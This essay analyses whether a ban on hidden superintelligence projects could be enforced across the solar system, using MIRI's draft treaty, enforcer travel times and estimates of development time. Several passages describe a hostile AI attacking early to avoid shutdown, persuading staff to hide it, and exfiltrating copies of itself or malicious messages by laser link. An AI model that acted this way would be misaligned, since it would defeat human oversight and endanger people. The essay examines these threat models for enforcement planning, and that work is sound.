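# Hidden AI Projects and Enforcement Travel Times Across the Solar System

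## The problem and the timing test

A hidden AI project is an undeclared effort to build AI that a ban or an international agreement forbids. Interdiction means stopping such a project, by physical force, inspection or remote shutdown, before it succeeds. No international ban on superintelligent AI exists today, though researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. On Earth, enforcers can reach almost any building within a day or two. If people or machines spread through the solar system and take computing hardware with them, the trip to a suspect site could take months or years, and even enforcers who left promptly might arrive after the work was finished. Whether a ban could hold over such distances depends largely on whether a project would need more time to succeed than its opponents would need to notice it and stop it.

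### The case for a ban

Four staff members at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a full treaty that shows what a ban might look like in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a commentary on each article and defines artificial superintelligence, for legal purposes, as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

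Their argument starts from how developers make AI models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. No one can reliably work out from the weights what goals the model will pursue, or edit them to install a chosen goal. Developers already fail at easier versions of this problem, since users still find ways to draw out answers that the companies try to block. A system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, could permanently disempower humanity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues think AI developers are not on course to solve the problem in time, but their case for a ban does not depend on that. Many specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk that Scher and colleagues argue would be intolerable in any other area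 of public safety.

They concede that a ban has drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and some governments might use the monitoring system against their own citizens. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

A voluntary halt would not be enough on this view, because the least cautious developer would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Most people count the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a partial success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb despite it, but a ban on superintelligence would fail altogether if it failed once. Enforcers would therefore have to arrive in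 time in every case, including the most remote one.

### How MIRI's agreement would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections, while the two leading powers ran their own intelligence efforts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead create a new international agency under a council of fifteen states, a majority of which could approve an inspection. Two members can presumably agree faster than fifteen, but under the consensus rule either could delay an inspection indefinitely. Both versions could probably work without every state joining. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling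 advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce the ban on states outside it.

Specialists measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. MIRI's agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and on-site inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models may use at most 10^23 FLOP. The top limit is strict by the standards of 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

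Since software is easy to copy and hard to see, the agreement works mainly through hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a narrow supply chain in which Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that TSMC relies on. The agreement measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Larger clusters must be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Owners cannot avoid this rule by splitting up their chips, because chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links, or work together on the same job.

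The limit of 16 H100s is partly meant to make large training runs slow. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast low-precision number format and run at half their theoretical speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. In the more precise 16-bit format, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about four years. The agreement also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because otherwise the computing power needed for a given capability would keep falling until a small unmonitored cluster was enough.

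The agreement sets out a series of steps against a suspected violator. A member that receives a formal query has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours, during which officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. If the violation is real, states can impose trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, or go to the UN Security Council. The last resort is Protective Actions, the agreement's term for sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of the chips, or a military strike on the hardware. In an emergency a state may go straight to these if it limits the harm, explains itself publicly and stops once the threat is gone. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian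 nuclear sites in June 2025.

One objection to this design is that it leaves too little time to respond. If AI chips remain, even under supervision, a state could defy the agreement by seizing its own monitored data centres and building a superintelligence before anyone reacted. Destroying the chips and the chip factories would lengthen the time this takes, called the "breakout time", to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reply that the benefits of keeping the chips are worth the shorter warning and that good verification and a firm will to enforce should be sufficient, but their reply depends on enforcers being close by.

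### Why distance matters

Both of MIRI's drafts assume that inspectors can reach a site within days. They require monitored clusters to be open to physical inspection, and suggest as a standard that a team should be able to get to any of them within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Less formal discussions tend to make the same assumption. Leicht observes in *escape velocity* that when people discuss how to deal with a runaway AI, they usually suggest sending troops into data centres or cutting off the electricity. He adds that by 2031 Earth may no longer be the best place to build a data centre.

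AI computing in space is still very small and, as far as the public record shows, confined to Earth orbit, so the question here is about a possible future. A Google test satellite launched in October 2026 carries four AI chips, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. Companies plan much larger machines. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a system of 72 processors that the two companies intend to launch in 2027. That system alone would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and it would fail the 12-hour standard even though it would orbit only a few hundred kilometres up. The legal position is less of a problem than physically getting an inspector to the chips. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft on its register, so a member's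 duties under the ban would extend to chips it had launched.

Distances beyond Earth orbit are usually measured in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the mean distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km, which light and radio signals cross in 8.3 minutes. The time a signal takes to travel between two places is called the light lag. The distances between Earth and the other planets change constantly because the planets orbit the Sun at different speeds.

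| Place | Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | Distance from Earth (AU) | One-way light lag from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 1.5 | 0.5–2.5 | 4–21 minutes |
| Asteroid belt | about 2.1–3.3 | 1.1–4.3 | 9–36 minutes |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 4.2–6.2 | 35–52 minutes |
| Saturn | 9.6 | 8.6–10.6 | 1.2–1.5 hours |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 18.2–20.2 | 2.5–2.8 hours |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 29.1–31.1 | 4.0–4.3 hours |

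These ranges treat every orbit as a circle. Real orbits are slightly elliptical, and Mars sometimes comes within 0.4 AU of Earth, but the table gives a fair idea of the scale. Mars at its farthest is about a thousand times as far away as the Moon, and Neptune is more than ten times farther again. The date also matters a lot for the nearer places. A project on Mars could be five times as far from Earth in one year as in the next.

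### The timing test

Enforcers succeed only if the time they need is shorter than the time they have. In symbols:

D + R < P + M

The right side is the time available. P, the development time, runs from the start of work, with the computing hardware in place, to the danger threshold. This threshold is the capability at which people outside the project could no longer reliably stop the AI system. M, the margin, is any extra time enforcers have if the true deadline falls later than the threshold. Otherwise, M is zero.

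On the left is the time that enforcers use up. D, the detection delay, runs from the start of work to the first evidence they could act on. R, the response time, runs from that evidence to the moment the project stops, and it has five parts:

- signal delay, while the evidence travels to whoever must decide and any order travels back out
- decision, including the checking of the evidence and any vote
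- preparation of a crew or a machine, a vehicle and its supplies
- transit from the enforcer's base to the site
- action on site, up to the point where the enforcers have confirmed that the work has stopped

P is close to the breakout time in MIRI's discussion, but a little narrower. Breakout time includes the years that a country without chips would spend acquiring them, whereas P is measured only from when the hardware is ready. D is measured from the same moment, so it is negative if enforcers learn of a project while its builders are still shipping chips to the site. Much of the value of tracking chips from the factory onwards comes from giving enforcers this head start.

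In a simple case on Earth, a hidden project needs 12 months to reach the danger threshold, and the margin is zero. Enforcers find it after 5 months and stop it 1 month later. D + R is 5 + 1 = 6 months and P + M is 12 months, so the enforcers have 6 months to spare. The month of response might consist of two weeks to decide, a week to prepare, two days to travel and a week on site, with negligible signal delay. This split is illustrative, but it is fairly close to the pace that MIRI's deadlines of 24 hours and five days imply, once some time is added for argument in the council.

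Those 6 spare months also protect the enforcers if they overestimate P, which they would have to infer from what they had learned about the project's chips and methods. If the project really needed only 7 months, the enforcers would still arrive in time.

If the project were somewhere that takes 9 months to reach instead of two days, and the enforcers detected it and decided to act just as quickly, the response time would rise from 1 month to about 10. D + R would then be 5 + 10 = 15 months. The project would still cross the danger threshold at 12 months, about 3 months before the enforcers arrived.

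Better administration would not rescue them. If they cut decision, preparation and action on site to nothing at all, D + R would still be 14 months. Earlier detection would help more, but they would have to find the project within its first 2 months instead of its first 5, and then they would have no allowance for error. It is often more useful to turn the test round and ask how long a journey the enforcers can afford:

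transit < P + M − D − (signal delay + decision + preparation + action on site)

With the figures above, an enforcer has about 6 months to travel. The enforcer's reach is the greatest distance it can cover in that time. Reach depends on the project as well as the spacecraft, since an enforcer can start from much farther away and still arrive in time if the project needs three years to succeed rather than three months.

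Only two of the quantities, signal delay and transit time, depend directly on distance, and transit is far longer. A message from Neptune takes a little over 4 hours to arrive, and a question and its answer take under 9, while a 9-month journey takes about 6,600 hours. Signal delay would be a serious nuisance to anyone operating equipment remotely, but it adds very little to the sum.

The other quantities depend on distance indirectly or not at all. Committees take as long to decide about a site near Saturn as about one on Earth, apart from the hours they spend waiting for replies. Preparation may take longer for a distant target, because the vehicle must carry more and may have to wait until the planets are suitably placed. Action on site takes roughly the same time anywhere, though a crew far from home cannot call for reinforcements. D does not include distance directly, but a remote site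 has fewer neighbours to report it and is harder to observe. P does not necessarily change with distance, because a given set of chips performs the same number of operations per second at Jupiter as on Earth, but power, cooling and repairs may be harder to obtain there. M depends on how much harm the system could do from its location.

If the journey alone takes longer than P + M, neither better detection after the work begins nor a faster decision can make the test pass. The enforcers would have to leave before the project started, stop it without travelling, or already have someone stationed nearby.

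## Choosing the deadline: what counts as too late

Analysts who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about which deadline the timing test should use. The strictest choice is the danger threshold, where enforcers have lost as soon as a system exists that outsiders cannot reliably stop, even if it has not left one building on Mars. A more lenient choice is the moment when the system first affects something elsewhere, by sending a copy of itself or an attack over a radio or laser link. The most lenient is the moment when it has built enough industry to launch self-replicating craft, which could mine raw materials wherever they landed and build more of themselves. A later deadline gives a larger margin M.

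A week of margin after the threshold is worth less to enforcers than a week before it. Before the threshold, they face people and ordinary software, and can expect to shut the project down if they reach the site. Afterwards, by definition, they can't count on being able to shut it down. The system might have persuaded the staff to hide it, or taken control of the site's machinery. Enforcers would probably have to destroy the hardware from a distance, and would need to be sure they had destroyed all of it.

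The system might also use the margin quickly. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis of whether well-behaved AI could protect people from hostile AI, describes a "blitz" in which a system attacks early, despite poor odds, because it expects its developers to shut it down or delete it. A system that knew an enforcement craft was on its way would have the same motive, and a craft bound for Mars would give it months to act. The margins below are based on the system starting at once, so they are the least enforcers could expect.

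### How long a copy takes to send

A model of about 2 terabytes is the size of a trillion weights at two bytes each. There are eight bits in a byte, so the file contains 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 25 megabits (25 million bits) per second, the sending time is:

16 × 10^12 bits ÷ (25 × 10^6 bits per second) = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days

Travelling at light speed, the last bits then take about 12 minutes to arrive from Mars at a distance of 1.5 AU, and a little over 4 hours from Neptune. An enforcer at the site cannot call back a signal that has already left, but defenders at the receiving end can still use this time to switch off the receiver.

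The rate of 25 megabits per second is realistic for Mars. In April 2024, NASA received data at that rate from an experimental laser transmitter on its Psyche spacecraft, about 225 million km away, which is a fairly typical distance between Earth and Mars. NASA also received 267 megabits per second, the transmitter's maximum, from 53 million km, about as close as Mars ever comes. From 390 million km, a little short of Mars at its farthest, the sustained rate was 6.25 megabits per second. The 2-terabyte file would take 17 hours at the highest of these rates and 30 days at the lowest.

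All of these times assume that the link never drops. Clouds interrupt a laser, and a single ground station loses sight of the sender as Earth turns. In 65 sessions over nearly two years, NASA (2025) received 13.6 terabits from Psyche, which is less than one copy of the model. The total is low mostly because the team seldom used the link. Sending 13.6 terabits continuously at 25 megabits per second would take only 6.3 days.

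Sending the file from Neptune with the same equipment would take much longer, about 8 years. The data rate falls with the square of the distance, and confirming this was one of the main goals of the Psyche experiment. Neptune, at 30 AU, is 20 times as far away as Psyche was in April 2024, so the rate would be 1/400 as high, about 0.06 megabits per second.

Enforcers could not safely rely on those 8 years. Psyche's transmitter was a small experiment aboard a spacecraft built for another purpose, and anyone able to power a data centre at Neptune could presumably build a better one. If another settlement near Neptune had suitable hardware, a copy could also be sent there instead of to Earth, which would take less than a day at Psyche's top rate.

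A copy needs somewhere to run, which helps defenders somewhat. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unsupervised have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.28 terabytes in total. That is too little to hold the whole model at once, although a version compressed to half the size would fit. Receivers are also conspicuous. NASA's main receiving station for Psyche was the 5-metre Hale Telescope in California, and a coalition that already tracked chips could also monitor telescopes of that size.

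Neither safeguard would do much against an attack by signal, which needs far less data than a copy. Ten megabytes of malicious software or persuasive messages would take about 3 seconds to send at 25 megabits per second, or about 20 minutes from Neptune with Psyche's equipment.

### How long industry takes to build

No one knows how quickly an advanced AI could build an industrial base on another planet. The time depends on how much machinery it starts with, how much it needs, and how long the machinery takes to double itself. Suppose a system starts with 100 tonnes and needs a million tonnes before it can launch anything dangerous. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if the machinery doubled every year and about 13 months if it doubled every month. Both masses are guesses, and a system that could do serious damage with one small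 self-replicating craft would need much less machinery.

Destroying the project after the craft have left no longer stops them, so their flight time is not part of M. That time would still let people elsewhere prepare. Voyager 2 took 12 years to get from Earth to Neptune, and a return journey at similar speeds would give years of warning. A craft that reached 1% of the speed of light would cover the same distance in 17 days.

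| Deadline | M at Mars | M at Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| The system crosses the danger threshold | 0 | 0 |
| A 10-megabyte attack reaches Earth | 4–21 minutes | about 4.5 hours |
| A 2-terabyte copy reaches Earth | 7.4 days at 1.5 AU (range 17 hours to a month or more) | about 8 years with Psyche's equipment, 7.6 days with a link 400 times better |
| The system launches self-replicating craft | unknown, perhaps 1–13 years | unknown, probably longer than at Mars |

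In the earlier example of a site 9 months away, enforcers arrived about 3 months too late. An extra 7.4 days while a copy was being sent would make no practical difference, but an extra 13 months while the system built its industry would let them arrive with 10 months to spare. For enforcers who have to travel, the choice of deadline is therefore mostly between the threshold and the launch of craft. It depends on whether the rest of civilisation could survive for a year or more with a dangerous AI at large on another planet.

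### The case that only the threshold counts

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a single hostile superintelligence could destroy a civilisation of any size. The essay points out that some disasters spread, and so disputes the common expectation that settling other stars will make humanity safer because no single disaster could reach every settlement. The clearest example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops into a more stable state. The change would travel outwards at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path, so nobody could see it coming or defend against it.

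Stone's argument about AI starts from the observation that destroying things has always been easier than building or protecting them. Countries take centuries to develop, and nuclear weapons could now destroy any of them within an hour. Stone expects this gap to widen until, at the limits of technology, no defence works. A friendly superintelligence protecting most of the galaxy would not help much, because a hostile one elsewhere could choose a weapon that has no counter. This would be especially likely if the hostile system did not have survival as a goal, for instance because someone had built it to end large-scale suffering by ending life. Stone puts the chance that a superintelligence could end a galactic civilisation at 80%.

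More settlements also mean more chances for someone to build such a system. In a comment on Stone's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle a lost planet, so spreading out helps at first, and the total risk is lowest with about 6 planets. With a million planets, the chance that one of them destroys everyone is about 63% per century. The solar system will not have a million independent governments for a long time, but the same arithmetic applies to a ban that a single failure would defeat. If 50 settlements each had a 1% chance per century of hosting a hidden project that succeeded, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%.

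Stone calls the claim about offence a minority view, is particularly unsure about it, and now thinks defence probably has the advantage in space. The claim also does not quite establish that the threshold is the deadline, because a system that has only just become too capable to stop reliably is still far from the limits of technology. Triggering vacuum decay, if it is possible, would take an extraordinary concentration of energy, and presumably a great deal of industry. So even if Stone is right about the final outcome, enforcers might have until the system had built its weapon. The threshold is the true deadline only if nobody could dislodge the system in the meantime. This is easier to believe far from Earth than on it, since the system could spend the enforcers' whole journey preparing for them.

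A hostile AI could threaten Earth without exotic physics. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a system that escapes into space while the AIs that protect humanity stay at home, perhaps because the governments that control them have no interest in space. With enough material, the escaped system could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or steer a large asteroid into the planet. Defenders must therefore control enough resources to beat any weapon that could be made from the resources they don't control. One reader objected that a thin structure of that size would be easy to break, and that an AI on Earth could wreck it with a cheap projectile before it was finished. The author agreed but answered that a system farther out could make the same preparations more safely. This seems right to me on timing, because a projectile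 aimed at Neptune would have to make the same long trip as an enforcer.

### The case for containment

Other writers think a civilisation with enough of a head start could live with a hostile AI. The most developed version of this view is in a comment on Otto's (2023) post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. Otto holds that making one powerful AI safe is not enough, because people are safe only if nobody ever builds an unsafe one. That leaves three possible solutions: a safe AI that takes some drastic step to prevent rivals, lasting regulation, or a world in which defence beats attack. Otto bets that attack will beat defence, and so prefers regulation.

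The commenter disagrees with the bet. An AI that people could trust to do research and run industry and security forces would push technology as far as it could go and claim the unused resources of space. A hostile AI that appeared later might catch up in knowledge, but it would still have far fewer factories, chips and weapons. The larger civilisation could block engineered diseases with barriers, detection and sterilisation, find the flaws in its own software before a poorer attacker did, and meet each missile with a huge number of interceptors. If a small group could destroy everything with something like vacuum decay, the larger civilisation would discover this first and could negotiate a ban or enforce one.

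Several comments on Stone's essay support the same conclusion. Lukas Finnveden puts the chance that attack has the advantage in space below 50%, because a long-range attacker must concentrate its energy on a very small area, which a defender can avoid by moving unpredictably. Finnveden also expects very capable AI to arrive well before people settle other stars, which would leave time to find solutions. Another commenter suggests sending AI monitors with the settlers. A third, Sharmake, thinks AI will advance so quickly that rogue settlers would have little time to get out of reach.

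However, the defender's advantage depends heavily on scale. In a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin explains an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about a war between two civilisations that each occupy a galaxy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, so an attacker with lasers sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker has almost no chance of hitting billions of habitats that move at random. A projectile at 90% of the speed of light would give the defender up to 250,000 years of warning. Wiblin adds that none of this protects a civilisation clustered around Earth, Mars and a few other objects with predictable orbits.

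Within the solar system, the defender loses most of this advantage. An attacker at Neptune sees the inner planets as they were about 4 hours earlier, and its beam takes another 4 hours to reach them. In that time, a habitat accelerating at random at a thousandth of Earth's gravity could end up more than 4,000 km from where the attacker expected it, but Earth cannot be moved out of the way. A projectile launched from Neptune at 90% of the speed of light would arrive less than half an hour after the light from its launch.

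### Containment in a world under a ban

A bigger problem for the containment argument is the order of events. The commenter's civilisation already has trusted advanced AI and has had years to expand before a hostile rival appears. Under a ban that holds everywhere except at one hidden site, the hostile system comes first, and its opponents might have only the weaker models the ban allows.

They would still have far more industry. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, roughly 350,000 times as much as a hidden project using 10 megawatts. But that lead lasts for only 18 doublings, which is 18 years if the system's industry doubles every year and 18 months if it doubles every month. Earth's industry also can't be used against a site near Neptune until someone has sent a weapon there.

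Otto's answer to the commenter raises two further doubts. The first is that a trustworthy AI would have to respect the wishes of the people it served, and many of them would be frightened by a machine-run industrial base in space, even a friendly one, so they might hold it back for a long time. The second is that an AI capable of taking over the world might not be capable of building large-scale industry in space. This would weaken the defence the commenter imagines, but it would also slow down a hostile system at a remote site and give enforcers more time.

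Distance provides some containment against craft, which might take years to arrive from the outer planets, but a signal takes only hours. To contain a system that could send signals, defenders would have to stop every vulnerable person and computer from receiving them. They might manage this for a small outpost near Neptune by cutting off contact as soon as they had evidence of a violation. A large settlement on Mars would be much harder to isolate, since it would probably exchange messages with Earth all day and depend on them for trade and repairs. In either case, the quarantine would start too late if the system had crossed the threshold before anyone detected the project.

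Enforcers in a world under a ban should therefore plan on a margin of zero. They may have longer, particularly if a new system needs years to build anything, but counting on that would mean guessing the abilities of a machine nobody had yet seen. It would be reasonable to assume a margin of a year or more if trustworthy advanced AI had already spread through the solar system, but then, as the commenter points out, most of the reason for the ban would be gone.

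## How long a hidden project needs

Enforcers can't count on any margin, so they have only the development time P. P is easiest to estimate for a project on Earth, where builders can get power, cooling and spare parts. It depends on how many chips the project has, how good a model it starts from, and how much AI can speed up its own development. The last of these is the most uncertain.

### Training time

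The time needed for a single training run is simple to calculate:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run project. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s therefore takes:

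10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 58 days |

The 83-minute figure is only theoretical, because nobody could spread such a small job efficiently over so many chips. The 5 years for 16 chips is a little longer than the 4 years under MIRI's assumptions, which include a higher utilisation of 50%.

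Judging by DeepSeek-V3, 40% utilisation is realistic but slightly generous to the project. DeepSeek-V3's developers trained it with 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Dividing the model's 3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, or 30% utilisation.

A single run can also be a misleading guide to the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek's chip time cost less than $5.6 million at $2 an hour, but the policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to a US House committee in 2025 that this covered only the final, successful run. It left out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning, and the computing needed to run the finished model. Some commentators had taken it as the cost of developing the model.

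A hidden project would have to do this work too. If its experiments used four times as much computing as the final run, the 58 days in the table would become 290. More chips would not speed up all of it, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they design the next. A large run can also fail halfway through, or produce a model that is no better than the last one. The formula therefore gives a minimum for P, unless the project can start with a model that someone else has trained.

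### Where the project starts

Most hidden projects could start from an existing open-weight model. The developers of such a model publish its weights, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Many copies already exist, and no ban could recall them all. A project would have to start from scratch only if its builders were trying a completely different kind of AI, for which existing models were little help. Some researchers expect a much more efficient learning algorithm that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. If they are right, P would depend mainly on when somebody had the idea, and enforcers could not work this out from the number of chips.

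In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind the best models on public sale and further behind the models that leading companies have not released. Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese lag at six months, which is a fair working figure for the gap between open-weight models and those on public sale.

A stolen copy of a frontier model would save the project at least those months. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, argued that the incentive to steal such models is growing because leading models have begun to give their owners an advantage in cybersecurity. Lohn's example was Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try, so a government that wanted to know what it could do would have to steal it.

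Lohn lists the weights, the algorithms and practical know-how of training, and the chips as separate targets for a thief. Someone who stole only the weights could run the model and train it further, but would not have the methods for building a better one. They might ask the stolen model to work out those methods, so a copy becomes much more valuable to a hidden project once AI can do AI research by itself.

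### From automated coding to the danger threshold

The best-known estimates of what happens after that come from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. They start from a milestone called Automated Coder, which the project defines as the point at which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They end at "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

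The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, allows 18 months at full speed to get from one to the other. The authors give this as an example and say they are very unsure how fast progress would be. Their forecasting model has produced medians of 9 to 18 months for this stage, but it also gives a 10% chance that the stage takes longer than 3.6 years or longer than 15.5 years, depending on whose assumptions it uses.

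The danger threshold may be somewhat higher than top-expert AI. The AI Futures Project's recommended plan for the world depends on holding AI at about the top-expert level for several years, in guarded data centres where other AIs and human staff watch everything it does. If this worked, the threshold would lie somewhere between that level and superintelligence. But a hidden project would probably have far fewer guards and less reason to be careful, and outsiders would not be able to watch the system. Enforcers should therefore treat top-expert AI as the threshold. For a project running at full speed, using the higher threshold would add only a few months to the time it needs.

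The starting point matters more because Automated Coder is still a forecast, and a project that began with a late-2026 model would first have to reach that milestone. The nonprofit's latest scenario puts it in early 2030 if nobody intervenes. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI research had about an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028. Even a leading company might therefore need two or three years before the 18 months began.

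### A hidden project with few chips

All these figures are for companies that can buy as many chips as they can afford. In the same scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to register their chips, inspect each other's data centres and slow down AI development together, but either government might keep some chips back and train a dangerous AI in secret. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a hidden project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

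The authors think a hidden project would need ten years for work that a leading company could do in one or two, even though the plan would make nearly all AI research public. They argue that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the project would have very little. They designed the plan to preserve this dependence. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, the member states would improve AI mainly by building larger data centres and not by looking for better algorithms, because they could switch off a data centre in an emergency but could not take back a leaked algorithm.

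Accounts differ on the size of the hidden project. Alexander's 1.5% is his own figure, as Hamamoto points out, and the main text of the scenario says that neither side could hide more than about 1%. The authors' explanation of why the project would be so slow uses 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, whereas 1.5% would be 3 million.

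The figures probably measure different things. The authors estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, so 1.5% is close to the top and 500,000 is towards the bottom. Their middle estimate was at one point about 1.5 million, before allowing for chips that inspectors might find later. In the scenario, many untraced chips have been scrapped by their owners or sold by smugglers who kept no records, so not all of them would be available to a secret project.

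There is precedent for hiding half a million chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, despite American export controls. A hidden project would also need to bring its chips together and power them, which is harder than smuggling them.

A model by an economist at Texas A&M University gives a rough check on the claim of more than a decade. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the speed of AI research rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so four times as many chips make research only twice as fast. About half of the 200 million chips in the scenario do AI research. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of these, or 25 million. A project with 500,000 chips has one-fiftieth as many, so its research would be about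 7 times slower.

There is a further handicap. In Gan's model, the leading company's computing doubles every six months, and it needs this growth to finish in 18 months. If it had to make do with the chips it started with, it would need about 32 months. A hidden project cut off from new supplies would be in that position, and at one-seventh of the speed it would take:

32 months × √(25 million ÷ 500,000) = about 19 years

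With 3 million chips, a hidden project would need 7.6 years. These figures assume that the project learns nothing from anyone else, so leaks would shorten them. "More than a decade" therefore looks reasonable, though a project with Alexander's 1.5% of chips might need rather less time.

By the same arithmetic, a stolen frontier model would save a hidden project more time than the six-month gap. A project that works 7 times more slowly than the leading company would need about three and a half years to make six months of the leader's progress.

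A value of P above ten years might not stop people from attempting a hidden project. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project in its scenario has less than a 10% chance of success, including the risk of discovery, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader objected on the group's blog that a country might join the agreement and cheat anyway, because it would gain from slowing its rival even if its own hidden project failed.

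P would also fall over time, so any estimate of it needs a date. Alexander notes that chips and algorithms improve every year, so an AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city might eventually need only a university's equipment. If a dangerous training run takes 10^27 FLOP today and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the run would take 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years, and 1,000 chips could complete it in 29 days instead of 79 years.

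### Catching up with a paused frontier

Gan focuses mainly on a different case, in which a leading country halts its AI development while a follower, 6 months behind, secretly continues. The follower makes progress through its own research, at a speed of *a*, and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. This knowledge closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower closes it at a speed of *a* + δG.

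Gan estimates that the follower initially owes 81% of its progress to the leader. Taking this as 80% makes the arithmetic easier. If the gap is measured in months of progress at the follower's starting speed, G begins at 6, *a* is 0.2 and δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 0.133. When the follower has closed half the gap, its speed has dropped from 1 to 0.6. Just before it catches up, there is almost nothing left to learn from the leader, and it moves at only 0.2. With G₀ for the starting gap and ln for the natural logarithm, the total time is:

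catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀ ÷ *a*) ÷ δ = ln 5 ÷ 0.133 = about 12 months

So the follower needs twice as long as the 6-month lead suggests.

If it waits before cheating, however, it needs less time, even though neither country's AI has improved. Gan assumes that both countries go on installing chips during the pause and that their computing doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule, the follower's own research then becomes twice as fast every year. After one year *a* is 0.4, and the formula gives ln 3 ÷ 0.133, or 8.2 months. After two years *a* is 0.8, and the answer is 5.2 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives similar results:

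| Start of secret work | Catch-up time in Gan's full model |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 12 months |
| After 6 months | 10.3 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

Over two years, the follower's own research becomes four times as fast but its catch-up time only halves, because extra chips do not help it learn more from the leader. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would gain more from waiting. If it had as much computing power as the leader and was still 6 months behind, catching up would take 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.4 months after one year and 1.2 months after two.

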